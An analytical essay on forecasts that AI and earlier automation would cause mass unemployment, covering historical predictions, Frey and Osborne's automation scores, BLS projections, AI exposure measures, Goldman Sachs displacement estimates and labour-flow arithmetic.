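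In another study from the same years, J. David Roessner of the Georgia Institute of Technology assumed that breakthroughs in voice input and artificial intelligence would sharply reduce clerical work in banking and insurance during the 1990s. Hunt and Hunt asked whether anyone would seriously base policy on a technology that had been "kicking around research labs since the 1950s". The breakthroughs came decades later than Roessner assumed.

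### From *The End of Work* to radiology

The American social critic Jeremy Rifkin revived the general argument in *The End of Work* (1995). He wrote that computers were eliminating jobs in farming, manufacturing and services at the same time, and that the new information industries would employ too few people to make up for it. Earlier displaced workers had moved from farms to factories and from factories to offices, but Rifkin thought that this time no other sector would be able to absorb them. Amodei makes a very similar argument about AI. Rifkin described the process as already under way but did not predict a year or an unemployment rate. Unemployment was about 5.6% when the book appeared and about 4% five years later.

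In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025, and 48% said yes. The US unemployment rate was about 6% at the time and between 4% and 4.5% for most of 2025, but it doesn't measure how many jobs a technology has displaced or created, and no other official statistic does either. The answer also depends on what "created" means. *False Alarmism* (Atkinson and Wu, 2017) classified changes in US occupations since 1850 and found that technology had never directly created more jobs than it eliminated in any decade. From 2010 to 2015 it created about six for every ten it eliminated. Employment grew anyway, because people spent the savings on other things. If only directly created jobs count, the 48% may have been right, but that would not have implied higher unemployment.

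The World Economic Forum has published forecasts of job gains and losses since 2016. Its first report, based on a survey of large employers in 15 economies, forecast a net loss of about 5 million jobs by 2020. The 2020 report forecast a net gain of 12 million by 2025, the 2023 report a net loss of 14 million by 2027, and the 2025 report a net gain of 78 million by 2030. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the reports cover different groups of countries and the later ones include causes such as climate policy and ageing populations. Even so, forecasts that keep switching between net losses and net gains are a poor guide to whether jobs are about to disappear. The 2016 forecast can't be checked, because the pandemic disrupted employment in 2020 and nobody can separate out the jobs lost to technology.

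The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made the most specific claim. In November 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The ten years ended in November 2026. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025, when Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI could read scans better than radiologists without making them redundant, because they also talk to patients and other doctors, carry out procedures and decide which scans to order.

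The table leaves out Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, because they assessed what machines could do and did not forecast unemployment.

| Prediction | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers will displace clerks in large numbers (1960s, as recalled by Riche) | None | Clerical jobs grew by about 85% from 1960 to 1980 | Wrong |
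| Almost no new private-sector jobs if automation reaches services (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution) | "Coming years" | Private employment grew, and unemployment fell to 3.5% in 1969 | Wrong |
| No sharp break in technical progress, so unemployment will depend on demand (National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress) | About 1975 | No such break, but 8.5% unemployment in the 1975 recession | Right |
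| People will go the way of farm horses (Leontief) | None | Not so far | Too vague |
| No dramatic unemployment if the transition is smooth (Leontief and Duchin) | 2000 | Unemployment of about 4% | Right |
| Clerical jobs will shrink slightly (Leontief and Duchin) | 1995 | They grew | Wrong |
| Too little new work for those whom computers displace (Rifkin) | None, but already under way | Unemployment fell to about 4% by 2000 | Wrong |
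| Technology will displace more jobs than it creates (48% of Pew's experts) | 2025 | No statistic measures it | Too vague |
| Net loss of about 5 million jobs in 15 economies (World Economic Forum, 2016) | 2020 | The pandemic intervened, and no statistic separates the causes | Too vague |
| AI will outdo radiologists, so stop training them (Hinton) | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Radiologists remained in short supply | Wrong about the jobs |

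Both correct predictions were that mass unemployment would not happen. None of the others included both an unemployment rate and a date. Amodei's forecast is vague about probability, but it is more precise than any of them.

### Why the predictions failed

The pessimists were often right that a machine would save labour, but they wrongly assumed that the amount of work was fixed. US clerical employment grew by about 4.1 million jobs between 1972 and 1982, and Hunt and Hunt attributed 3 million of these to general economic growth. Another 600,000 came from the faster growth of industries that employ many clerks. The remaining half million came from industries using more clerks relative to other staff, a figure that should have been negative if computers had been replacing clerks across the economy.

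In finance, probably the heaviest user of office computers, clerks' share of the staff fell, which eliminated about 138,000 clerical jobs. But growth in the economy and in finance added about 880,000, so clerical employment in finance rose by 37%. Computers may have caused part of that growth, because when a machine makes a service cheaper, people may buy more of it or spend what they save on something else. Riche noted that managers began to order reports and analyses that would previously have cost too much.

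A second reason is that most machines take over only part of a job. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*, argues that automating routine tasks raises the value of the tasks that only people can do, such as solving unfamiliar problems or using common sense. A secretary with a word processor spends less time typing and more time organising. Forecasters tend to miss this because, as Hunt and Hunt observed, seeing which jobs a machine threatens is far easier than imagining the jobs a growing economy will add. The US census counted 868 people operating computers and related equipment in 1950, and by 1980 there were more than 400,000.

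Adoption was also slow. One study for the 1966 commission looked at 20 major innovations and found that even after the Second World War it took about 14 years to get from a technical discovery to a commercial product. Another study, of 12 innovations in four industries, found that it took another 1 to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to adopt an innovation. Some jobs lasted much longer. Atkinson and Wu date the self-service lift to the 1920s, yet the United States had 114,473 lift operators in 1950, and the occupation didn't effectively disappear until about 1990.

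Slow adoption helps workers because it lets employers shrink their workforces by not replacing people who leave. Riche reported that relatively few employees had lost their jobs to new technology, partly because firms gave notice, retrained people and moved them to other posts. The losses then fall on young people who would have taken those jobs, and may barely show up in a national unemployment rate.

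### What a list of failures leaves out

Automation can ruin a town or a trade even when national unemployment is 4%, so this record doesn't show that it has never done workers much harm. Goldman Sachs came close to concluding otherwise in 2025 when it wrote that predictions of mass unemployment from automation have "a long history but a poor track record", which Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes.

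Some of the worst cases are in the 1966 commission's own report. Employment in coal mining fell by 46% from 1947 to 1954, and the commission's chairman called the mining region of Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope". The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Many of those who left, a large number of them Black Southerners, lacked the skills that city employers wanted and also faced discrimination. In the commission's words, they "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes an earlier case, in which artisans rioted after spinning and weaving machines displaced them.

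More recent cases are smaller but easier to measure. The number of US travel agents fell from 180,000 in 2000 to just over 90,000 in 2015. In an earlier paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that industrial robots may have reduced employment and wages between 1990 and 2007, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The effects were stronger among men, manual workers and people without a college degree, the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reported. These effects came from about one robot per thousand workers.

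None of these losses produced mass unemployment across the country, perhaps because each was either slow or small. Farming took a century to shrink from 41% of the US workforce in 1900 to 2% in 2000, according to Autor. Coal mining shrank fast but employed a small part of the workforce. Even in the years after 1947, when farm employment was falling unusually quickly, it fell by about 200,000 people a year, roughly 0.3% of all workers. For unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, the number of people out of work would have to rise by almost 3 million a year, or 1.7% of the labour force, after subtracting everyone who finds another job. None of the earlier losses was both as large and as fast as Amodei's forecast.

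The list is also a biased sample. People remember *The End of Work* because it was dramatic and wrong, and those who compile such lists usually want to reassure their readers. Few people quote the commission's projection that farm employment would fall by about another million by 1975, which was roughly right. Reassuring forecasts that failed also get little attention. Hunt and Hunt's criticism of the pessimists generally holds up well, but they wrote that the number of secretaries would "definitely increase". The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that it would grow by 30% from 1982 to 1995. Leontief and Duchin projected a fall of about 7% for a group that also included typists. The number of secretaries fell, so the pessimists were closer to the truth about the largest clerical occupation.

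A fair sample would include many such modest forecasts on both sides, and it would probably make the people who predict job losses look more accurate than this list does. Predictions of mass unemployment would still look wrong, since automation has not been the main cause of any large and lasting rise in US unemployment since the 1960s.

### Whether AI belongs with the earlier technologies

Optimists think the same forces will continue to operate. Atkinson and Wu, who want governments to speed up innovation, measured how much the mix of US occupations changed in each period by adding the jobs gained in growing occupations to the jobs lost in shrinking ones. The total was more than 50% of employment from 1850 to 1870 but only about 10% from 2000 to 2015. The economy had coped with far more change in the past, and they see no reason why it would stop coping, because "consumer wants are far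 from satisfied". Goldman Sachs expects AI to add about half a percentage point to the unemployment rate while workers adjust.

Amodei replies in his January 2026 essay that AI substitutes for human labour in general, so the jobs displaced workers would move to are exposed as well. The economist Anton Korinek told Transformer that new jobs will appear but machines will learn those too, leaving people "nothing to switch to". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, worries that AI could end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs". Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares AI with the machines of the industrial revolution, which ended the market value of physical strength. People then earned a living with their minds, and it isn't obvious what they would turn to if AI did the same to mental work.

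The weak point in the optimists' case is that unlimited wants guarantee unlimited demand for goods and services, but not for human labour. When word processors made offices cheaper to run, the money saved went to restaurants, hospitals and software firms, which had to hire people because no machine could do the work. If AI could do most of that work, the same spending would create far fewer jobs. Leontief's example of horses shows how this can happen. In the 19th century, railways increased the demand for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from the stations. A forecaster in 1900 could have cited decades of growing horse employment as proof that engines and horses complement each other. That record did not help predict that later engines would be able to do the horses' remaining work.

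The comparison is limited because people, unlike horses, can retrain, vote and own shares in the companies that automate their work. Even if machines were better than people at everything, computing power is scarce, so it would still make economic sense to leave some work to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. It guarantees that some work remains but not that it pays enough to live on, and Transformer reports the worry that cheap AI labour could push wages below that level. Many people might then stop looking for work, and they would not be counted in the unemployment rate.

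The disagreement is therefore about whether AI is, or soon will be, a general substitute for human labour. The history is relevant here because people have made this claim before. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wrote that machines' capabilities were rising faster than many people could keep pace with, which is almost exactly Amodei's point about retraining. It also quoted the US labour secretary, Willard Wirtz, as saying that the machines then in production had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma, which was plainly untrue of any machine in 1964. This is a good reason to ask for evidence when someone claims that AI, unlike all earlier technologies, can do whatever people can do.

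But the evidence is much better now. Wirtz's machines couldn't read a page or hold a conversation, while today's AI systems can do both, as well as write software and pass professional exams. The 1964 claim was wrong about what the technology could do, so its failure is little evidence of what would happen if the claim were true. Sceptics can still argue that it isn't true yet. In late 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would be ready to take over, or heavily assist with, only about 5% of jobs over the next decade. Transformer lists the remaining obstacles as robotics, unpredictable physical settings and work that takes many steps. AI agents have become much better at multi-step work since Acemoglu's estimate, and the other two obstacles protect plumbers more than junior analysts.

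The old record is more useful for judging how quickly unemployment could rise. The commission thought that most discoveries likely to have a significant economic effect within ten years would already be at least in commercial development. AI is past that stage, and a firm can start using it without rebuilding a factory. But the commission's inequality shows how much productivity would have to grow. Suppose output grows 10% a year, as in Amodei's scenario, while unemployment climbs from 4% to 20% over five years, with the labour force and working hours unchanged. Employment would shrink by about 3.6% a year, so output per worker would have to rise by about 14% a year. Between 1947 and 1965, a period that alarmed the committee, output per hour in the private economy rose by 3.2% a year. A rise to 10% unemployment with slower output growth would require much smaller productivity gains, but firms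 in many industries would still have to reorganise their work by 2030. Some of the innovations in the commission's studies took up to 15 years to reach half the firms in a single industry.

The past failures are therefore strong evidence against inferring mass unemployment directly from a machine's capabilities, since people have repeatedly made that inference and left out the same things each time. They are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a machine able to do nearly all paid work would leave people with little of it, because no such machine has existed. They also do not amount to many independent tests, because the predictions overlap in time, mostly concern one country, and often describe successive versions of the same technology, the computer. Amodei's forecast, however, requires more than the narrower claim. For unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, AI must become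 a near-general substitute for labour and firms must adopt it within about three and a half years. Roessner and Hinton were both roughly right about the direction of the technology but wrong about when people would lose their jobs to it.

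## How estimates of what AI can do become numbers of lost jobs

Most of the failed predictions went straight from what a machine could do to how many people would be out of work. Since about 2013, researchers have split that inference into steps that others can check. They list the tasks in an occupation, rate which of them a machine could do, and combine the ratings into a score. Then they multiply by the number of people in the occupation and assume some speed of adoption. In symbols,

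J(t) = Σ E × c × a(t) × d

*J(t)*, the number of jobs lost by date *t*, is the sum of *E* × *c* × *a(t)* × *d* over all occupations. *E* is the number of people in an occupation, and *c* is the share of their work that AI could do. *a(t)* is the share of that work that employers have handed to AI by date *t*, and *d* is the number of jobs they cut for each job's worth of work handed over. Suppose AI could do half the work of a million clerks, employers hand over a fifth of that half within three years, and they cut six jobs for every ten jobs' worth of work handed over. Then 60,000 clerks lose their jobs.

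Most of the work behind published estimates goes into *c*. Treating the result as a number of lost jobs in effect sets *a(t)* and *d* to 1, which would raise the figure for clerks from 60,000 to 500,000.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, who put about 47% of US employment at risk from computers. Their raw material was O\*NET, the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, which describes the tasks in each job and rates the abilities it calls for. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, retraced the calculation:

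1. At a workshop in Oxford, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning experts labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and otherwise a 0. Thirty-seven got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers and accountants. Surgeons, plumbers, waiters and clergy got a 0.
2. Frey and Osborne picked nine O\*NET ratings for things they believed machines found hard. Three concern dexterity and cramped workspaces, two concern creativity, and four concern social skills such as negotiating and caring for people.
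3. They trained a statistical classifier to predict the 70 labels from the nine ratings, then ran it on all 702 occupations for which they had data. Each occupation received a probability of belonging with the automatable ones.
4. They counted every worker in every occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as being at high risk.

A probability of 0.9 means that an occupation closely resembles those the workshop labelled 1, not that its jobs have a 90% chance of disappearing. It also doesn't specify a date. Frey and Osborne suggested "perhaps a decade or two" and wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take over. Elsewhere they wrote more boldly that computers were likely to replace the high-scoring occupations "relatively soon".

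The cut-off of 0.7 is arbitrary, and Coelli and Borland recalculated the result using other cut-offs. Their figure at 0.7 is slightly above 47%, possibly because they left out self-employed people.

| Cut-off | Share of US workers at high risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

The hand labels are a more serious weakness, because the classifier only extends them to other jobs. Coelli and Borland doubted that the experts knew much about some of the occupations. Accountants got a 1, meaning automatable, although O\*NET lists interviewing workers and conferring with company officials among their tasks. Coelli and Borland also objected that accountants have to interpret information, which they thought AI was unlikely to do, but that objection is much weaker now. Frey and Osborne argued that a need for dexterity protects a job, yet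 their own results gave higher probabilities of automation to occupations that demand more manual dexterity.

Nobody checked the scores against what machines were doing in workplaces. In 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said the scores seemed to imply that the number of US grounds workers would fall from 1 million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He said no robots were doing that work at the time. Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) quotes him in *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*.

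Other researchers got far lower numbers by scoring individual workers, since two people with the same job title may do different things. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, and concluded that 9% of US jobs were at risk. Hyee reports that a revised estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 10% for the United States and 14% on average across countries. But Coelli and Borland think most of the gap between Frey and Osborne's 47% and the 9% arises because the survey sorts people into only 39 broad groups of occupations, which averages out the extreme scores that Frey and Osborne's method produces. They think differences between workers explain little of it. Neither number is therefore a firm estimate of what machines could do.

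### What happened to the jobs at risk

Since Frey and Osborne did not forecast employment, the fair test is whether employment grew less in the occupations they rated high-risk than in the others. Coelli and Borland compared US employment in 701 occupations in 2013 and 2018. Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 3.5 percentage points less, a difference that could be due to chance. The full range of scores predicted growth slightly better. Employment in an occupation with an automation probability of 1 grew by 6.6 points less than in one with a probability of 0. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the scores explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth.

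An older, simpler classification, which divides jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or mental, predicted job growth better than Frey and Osborne's scores. Routine mental jobs, mainly in offices and sales, grew by about 1% over the five years, while the other groups grew by 11 to 12%. Once Coelli and Borland took this into account, the scores added nothing they could detect. The number of personal care aides, an occupation Frey and Osborne rated high-risk, nearly doubled to over 2 million.

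Handel ran a different test for BLS in 2022. He collected 27 occupations that widely read works on automation had named as vulnerable, such as truck drivers, cashiers, lawyers and fast-food workers, and looked up their employment from 2008 to 2018. A third test, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021), followed 38 groups of occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019.

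| Test | Growth of jobs at risk | Growth of the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland, US, 2013–18 | 7.4% | 10.9% (all other occupations) |
| BLS, US, 2008–18 | 7.5% | 6.6% (all jobs) |
| Georgieff and Milanez, 21 countries, 2012–19 | 6% | 18% (low-risk jobs) |

The international result is the most favorable to the capability method, because high-risk jobs grew only a third as fast as low-risk ones. Ratings of what machines can do may help predict which jobs will grow slowly. They did not help predict the number of jobs lost, because employment in the jobs at risk rose in all three tests.

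Steep declines in employment do occur, but in few occupations at a time. Handel found 81 US occupations that lost more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018, including typists, telephone operators and data entry keyers. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8% of all US jobs in 1999. A loss of 47% of all jobs would be twelve times as large. Most of these declines came from technologies that were already old, such as the personal computer.

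All of these tests end before the arrival of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, and Frey and Osborne's time range runs to 2033. The tests help in judging the method, but they are only weak evidence about what today's AI will do.

### The official projections

BLS instead starts with the size of the labour force and the growth of the economy. Every year it projects employment ten years ahead in about 800 occupations. It projects employment in each industry, then splits that among occupations using their current shares, unless it finds a reason in its research to change them. According to Handel, a typical adjustment is about 10% for a large occupation and 20 to 30% for a small one or a new trend. BLS also distinguishes between whether a technology is feasible, whether anyone has introduced it, and how far it has spread. Feasibility alone doesn't change a projection,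 because BLS waits for evidence that *a(t)* in the formula is above zero.

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the United States would add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, a rise of 3.5% (*Employment Projections*, 2026). It expected office and administrative jobs to shrink by 4%, or about 750,000, and computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3%, both partly because of AI.

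BLS's employment projections got the direction of change right for 86% of occupational groups from 2014 to 2024, according to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group, which would have been right 82% of the time because 18 of the 22 major groups grew. BLS also compared its projections with a naive rule under which each occupation keeps its share of employment. Its errors were 17% smaller than the rule's for major groups but only 7% smaller for detailed occupations. Maxim Massenkoff, an economist now at Anthropic, found that the projections also beat a simple extension of past trends. Handel reports that they did better than Frey and Osborne's scores at predicting how the high-, medium- and low-risk groups would change in size over eight years.

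The projections are less accurate about the size of changes in employment. In *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, Heppner (2024) found that they have understated the overall change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. BLS expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%. The projections were also far off for several of Handel's 27 occupations.

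| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Personal financial advisers | +30% | +30% |
| Cashiers | +4% | +3% |
| Ticket agents | +8% | −21% |
| Journalists | −6% | −28% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |

For the 26 occupations with both projected and actual growth figures, the projections were off by an average of about 15 percentage points. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the group as a whole grew by 7.5%, against a projected 7.8%. Even the steep declines are poor evidence for the automation forecasts, because BLS attributes programmers' job losses mostly to work moving abroad and telemarketers' mostly to caller ID and "do not call" registers.

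Tripling the projected loss of office jobs, to allow for the errors Heppner found, would bring it to about 2.3 million over ten years. That is 1.3% of all US jobs, far too few to bring unemployment near 10%. But the projections assume full employment in the final year, so, like Leontief and Duchin's full-employment scenario, they can show work moving from one occupation to another but not mass unemployment. BLS notes that its employment projections would not change if AI raised productivity equally in every industry.

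According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, BLS also assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, and it adjusts for AI only when the evidence is convincing. BLS writes that its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology moved much faster than in the past. Handel found that they performed poorly between 1978 and 1990, a period of rapid change. Citing these projections as evidence against Amodei is therefore circular, because they assume he is wrong.

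### Scores for today's AI

Newer estimates of *c* usually take the form of AI exposure scores, which measure how much of an occupation's work AI can do or is already used for. The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), a paper led by a team at OpenAI. It counts a task as exposed if a large language model could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. By that definition, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

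This is a much weaker condition than Frey and Osborne's, which required a machine to do the whole job. If someone's tasks all take equally long and AI halves the time for half of them, it saves a quarter of the working day. The worker still has a job unless the employer decides that three people can now do the work of four.

The scores depend heavily on who or what assigns them. Eloundou and colleagues used both people and OpenAI's GPT-4 as raters. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study in which Yin and colleagues gave the same instructions to three newer models, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Scores from different studies also correlate weakly, and sometimes negatively, so an occupation near the top of one list can be near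 the bottom of another. Frank and colleagues found that no single score predicted unemployment risk well, although a combination of five did better.

Another problem is that Eloundou and colleagues rated what AI could do in early 2023, so their scores probably understate what it can do today. One measure of progress since then is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is acceptable. When its developers published it in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Treating the 2023 scores as job losses, however, overstates AI's effect on employment, and nobody knows whether the two errors come close to cancelling.

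BLS now publishes its own exposure categories, which sort occupations into four groups from "low" to "very high". To make them, it combines three sets of scores that rate what AI could do with two that track what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. It first converts the scores into rankings, so "very high" means only that an occupation is more exposed than others. Some occupations would rank highest even if AI could do very little. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, BLS warns that the categories do not forecast employment, wages or productivity. They also do not estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or how many workers it will replace, so neither *a(t)* nor *d* can be read from them.

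Eloundou and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own work. They were unsure whether a job is just a list of tasks, and wrote that if it isn't, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". Lund and colleagues complain that others tend to drop such caveats when they reuse the scores in policy reports.

### Goldman Sachs's one worker in 11

The investment bank Goldman Sachs mostly avoids the occupation-by-occupation sum. In October 2026 its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Briggs had explained the 9% on the bank's podcast in June, in Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*. The calculation has two inputs. The first is that AI will raise productivity by 15% once firms have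 fully adopted it. The second is an elasticity, the percentage of workers that past technologies displaced for each 1% they added to productivity. Goldman's result implies an elasticity of about 0.6:

15% × 0.6 = 9%, or about 15 million workers over ten years

For comparison, if the economy's output stayed the same, a 15% rise in productivity would mean employers needed 13% less labour.

In August 2025 Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong put displacement at 6 to 7%, within a range of 3 to 14%. They assumed the same 15% gain in productivity, so the rise to 9% must have come from a change in how Goldman converts productivity into displaced workers. Goldman Sachs also calculated that 2.5% of US jobs would be at risk if firms only spread the current uses of AI across the economy and cut staff in proportion to the time saved.

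In January 2026, Goldman's Briggs and Dong estimated that AI could automate 25% of all work hours, as Fortune (2026) reported. If that happened and total output stayed the same, output per remaining hour would rise by a third. Goldman expects a rise of 15%, which is less than half as much.

The workers counted as "displaced" include people who soon find another job. On the podcast, Briggs first said that 9% of workers would be "reallocated to new positions", and they were later described as displaced in the October note. Briggs compared the shock to the late 1990s and early 2000s, which did not bring mass unemployment.

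The elasticity is the most questionable part. It comes from earlier technologies, so using it for AI assumes that AI will displace about as many workers for each point of productivity as those technologies did. Amodei expects AI to displace more, because he sees it as a general substitute for human labour. Goldman's calculation assumes he is wrong, so it doesn't test his claim, but its estimate of job losses is still large.

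Briggs also found that the displacement is unlikely to happen evenly over the ten years. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and held steady while the economy grew. Across 25 occupations that past technologies had disrupted, each one-percentage-point rise in the national unemployment rate went with an extra 4% fall in employment over five years. If AI follows this pattern, most of the 15 million would lose their jobs in the next recession or two.

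So far the effect is small. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimated that AI had reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year, or roughly 190,000 a year. That figure is net of the jobs AI helped create, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1.5 million displaced workers a year in the forecast.

### From faster tasks to more output

The 15% is a gain for the whole economy, and gains on single tasks usually lead to smaller gains at that scale. Software is the clearest case, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

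Simple arithmetic can account for a drop of this size. Suppose writing code takes up a share *s* of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, which is what a 180% rise amounts to. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks, takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

1 / [(1 − s) + s / 2.8]

This comes to 1.3 if *s* is about 36%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases could rise by at most 56% unless the other 64% of the work also got faster. These figures are only an illustration, since more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding, and some of the extra code may have been of little use. AI agents are also starting to take on testing and repair, which would raise the limit.

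Weak output gains limit how many people a firm can do without, but they don't always protect jobs. The download figures suggest that users did not want much more software, and a firm that can't sell more of its product may use the time saved to cut staff.

Employers also have to decide to use AI. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (Lee, 2026) lists cost, a firm's data, its managers' beliefs and its workers' cooperation among the factors that affect this decision. Firms tend to adopt AI first where they expect the largest returns, so results from early adopters may overstate the gains elsewhere. Experiments that give an AI tool to only some workers produce credible estimates of the time saved, but Lee points out that they reveal little about how quickly the tool will spread.

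### Where the largest error enters

Each step adds its own error. Raising Frey and Osborne's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 halves their result. Using a different model to do the rating can change average exposure by a factor of 3.6. The top of Goldman's 2025 range is almost five times the bottom.

Coelli and Borland mainly blame the hand labels, and they are probably right about dishwashers and grounds workers. But the forecasts would still have been wrong with better labels, because jobs often grew even where the technology worked. Automated financial advice has existed since the early 2000s, yet the number of human advisers rose by 30% between 2008 and 2018. Handel suggests that cheaper advice may have brought in customers who could not afford it before. The number of tax preparers grew by 5% between 1999 and 2009, when tax software was already widely available, and fell only in the following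 decade. A wrong rating makes the estimated loss too large or too small, but a wrong assumption about how employers and customers respond can lead to a forecast of job losses where there is a gain. The largest error therefore enters after the rating, at *a(t)* and *d*.

For a forecast with a deadline, *a(t)* matters most. Goldman's estimate of 15 million workers displaced over ten years averages 1.5 million a year. Even if none of them found other work, the number of unemployed people would rise only about half as fast as needed for a 10% unemployment rate by May 2030. If employers used the same AI to displace all 15 million by May 2030, the pace would be about 4.3 million a year, and unemployment would reach 10% if two-thirds of those workers were still looking for work then.

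## How lost jobs turn into a higher unemployment rate

Estimates like Goldman's count people who lose a job, but the unemployment rate includes them only while they are looking for another. About 1.6 million employed Americans became unemployed between September and October 2026, yet the rate barely changed because 1.9 million unemployed people found work. AI's effect on the rate therefore depends on both how many people lose their jobs and how quickly people find new ones.

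### The flow equation

Let *u* be the unemployment rate. The separation rate, *s*, is the share of employed people who become unemployed in a month, and the job-finding rate, *f*, is the share of unemployed people who find work in a month. Employed people make up 1 − *u* of the labour force, so *s*(1 − *u*) of it enters unemployment each month and *fu* leaves. Next month's rate is

u + s(1 − u) − fu

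The rate stops changing when the two flows are equal. Setting *s*(1 − *u*) equal to *fu* and solving for *u* gives the level at which it settles:

u = s / (s + f)

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026) puts *s* at 0.96% (1.56 million of 163.2 million employed people) and *f* at 26.2% (1.87 million of 7.1 million unemployed people). With those values, unemployment would settle at 3.5%. Averaging the BLS flows since May gives the same result. The actual rate in October was 4.1%. Most of the gap arises because the equation leaves out people entering and leaving the labour force. Including them raises the result to 4.0%. The examples below use the simpler equation with *s* = 1.2% and *f* = 28%, which give 4.1%.

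| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Separation rate needed if job-finding stays at 28% | Job-finding rate needed if separations stay at 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 7 million | 1.2% | 28% |
| 10% | 17 million | 3.1% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 34 million | 7.0% | 4.8% |

Job losses alone would raise unemployment to 10% only if the separation rate rose to more than two and a half times its present level. Slower hiring alone would do so only if the average job search lengthened from under four months to over nine. Smaller changes are enough if both happen together. For example, unemployment settles at about 10% with a separation rate of 1.8% and a job-finding rate of 16%.

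The unemployment rate also adjusts quickly. At today's pace of job loss and hiring, about 29% of any gap between the current rate and the level where it would settle closes each month, so about half closes in two months. Unemployment in any month mostly reflects job losses and hiring over the past six months.

### Ten million displaced workers

Suppose AI displaces 10 million Americans over five years, on top of ordinary job losses, and all of them look for work. That is about 167,000 people a month. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, so AI would add about a tenth to normal layoffs.

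The number of these people who are unemployed at any one time is the monthly inflow multiplied by the average length of their search, which is 1/*f* months. If they find jobs at the usual 28% a month:

167,000 / 0.28 ≈ 595,000 people, or 0.35% of the labour force

The unemployment rate would rise from 4.1% to about 4.5%. If only 10% of the workers who lost their jobs found work each month, the average search would last ten months and the rate would rise by about one percentage point.

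Past technologies suggest a figure nearer the low end. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study by two Goldman Sachs economists that followed more than 20,000 Americans over four decades. People who lost jobs in occupations disrupted by technology took about a month longer to find work than others who lost jobs. Adding a month to the search in the example lowers the job-finding rate to about 22% and raises unemployment by 0.45 percentage points. But the search could become much longer if AI also takes over the jobs these people would have moved to, as Amodei expects.

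The same arithmetic explains why Goldman can forecast high displacement but little unemployment. On the bank's podcast, Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs said that displacing 9% of workers over ten years would raise unemployment by less than one percentage point in any given year. Displacement at that pace would affect about 125,000 people a month, and even at a monthly job-finding rate of 10%, it would add only 0.7 points to the unemployment rate. Briggs also said that the US economy destroys about 29 million jobs a year and creates about 30 million. He estimated that creating jobs 5% faster would be enough to reabsorb everyone AI displaced.

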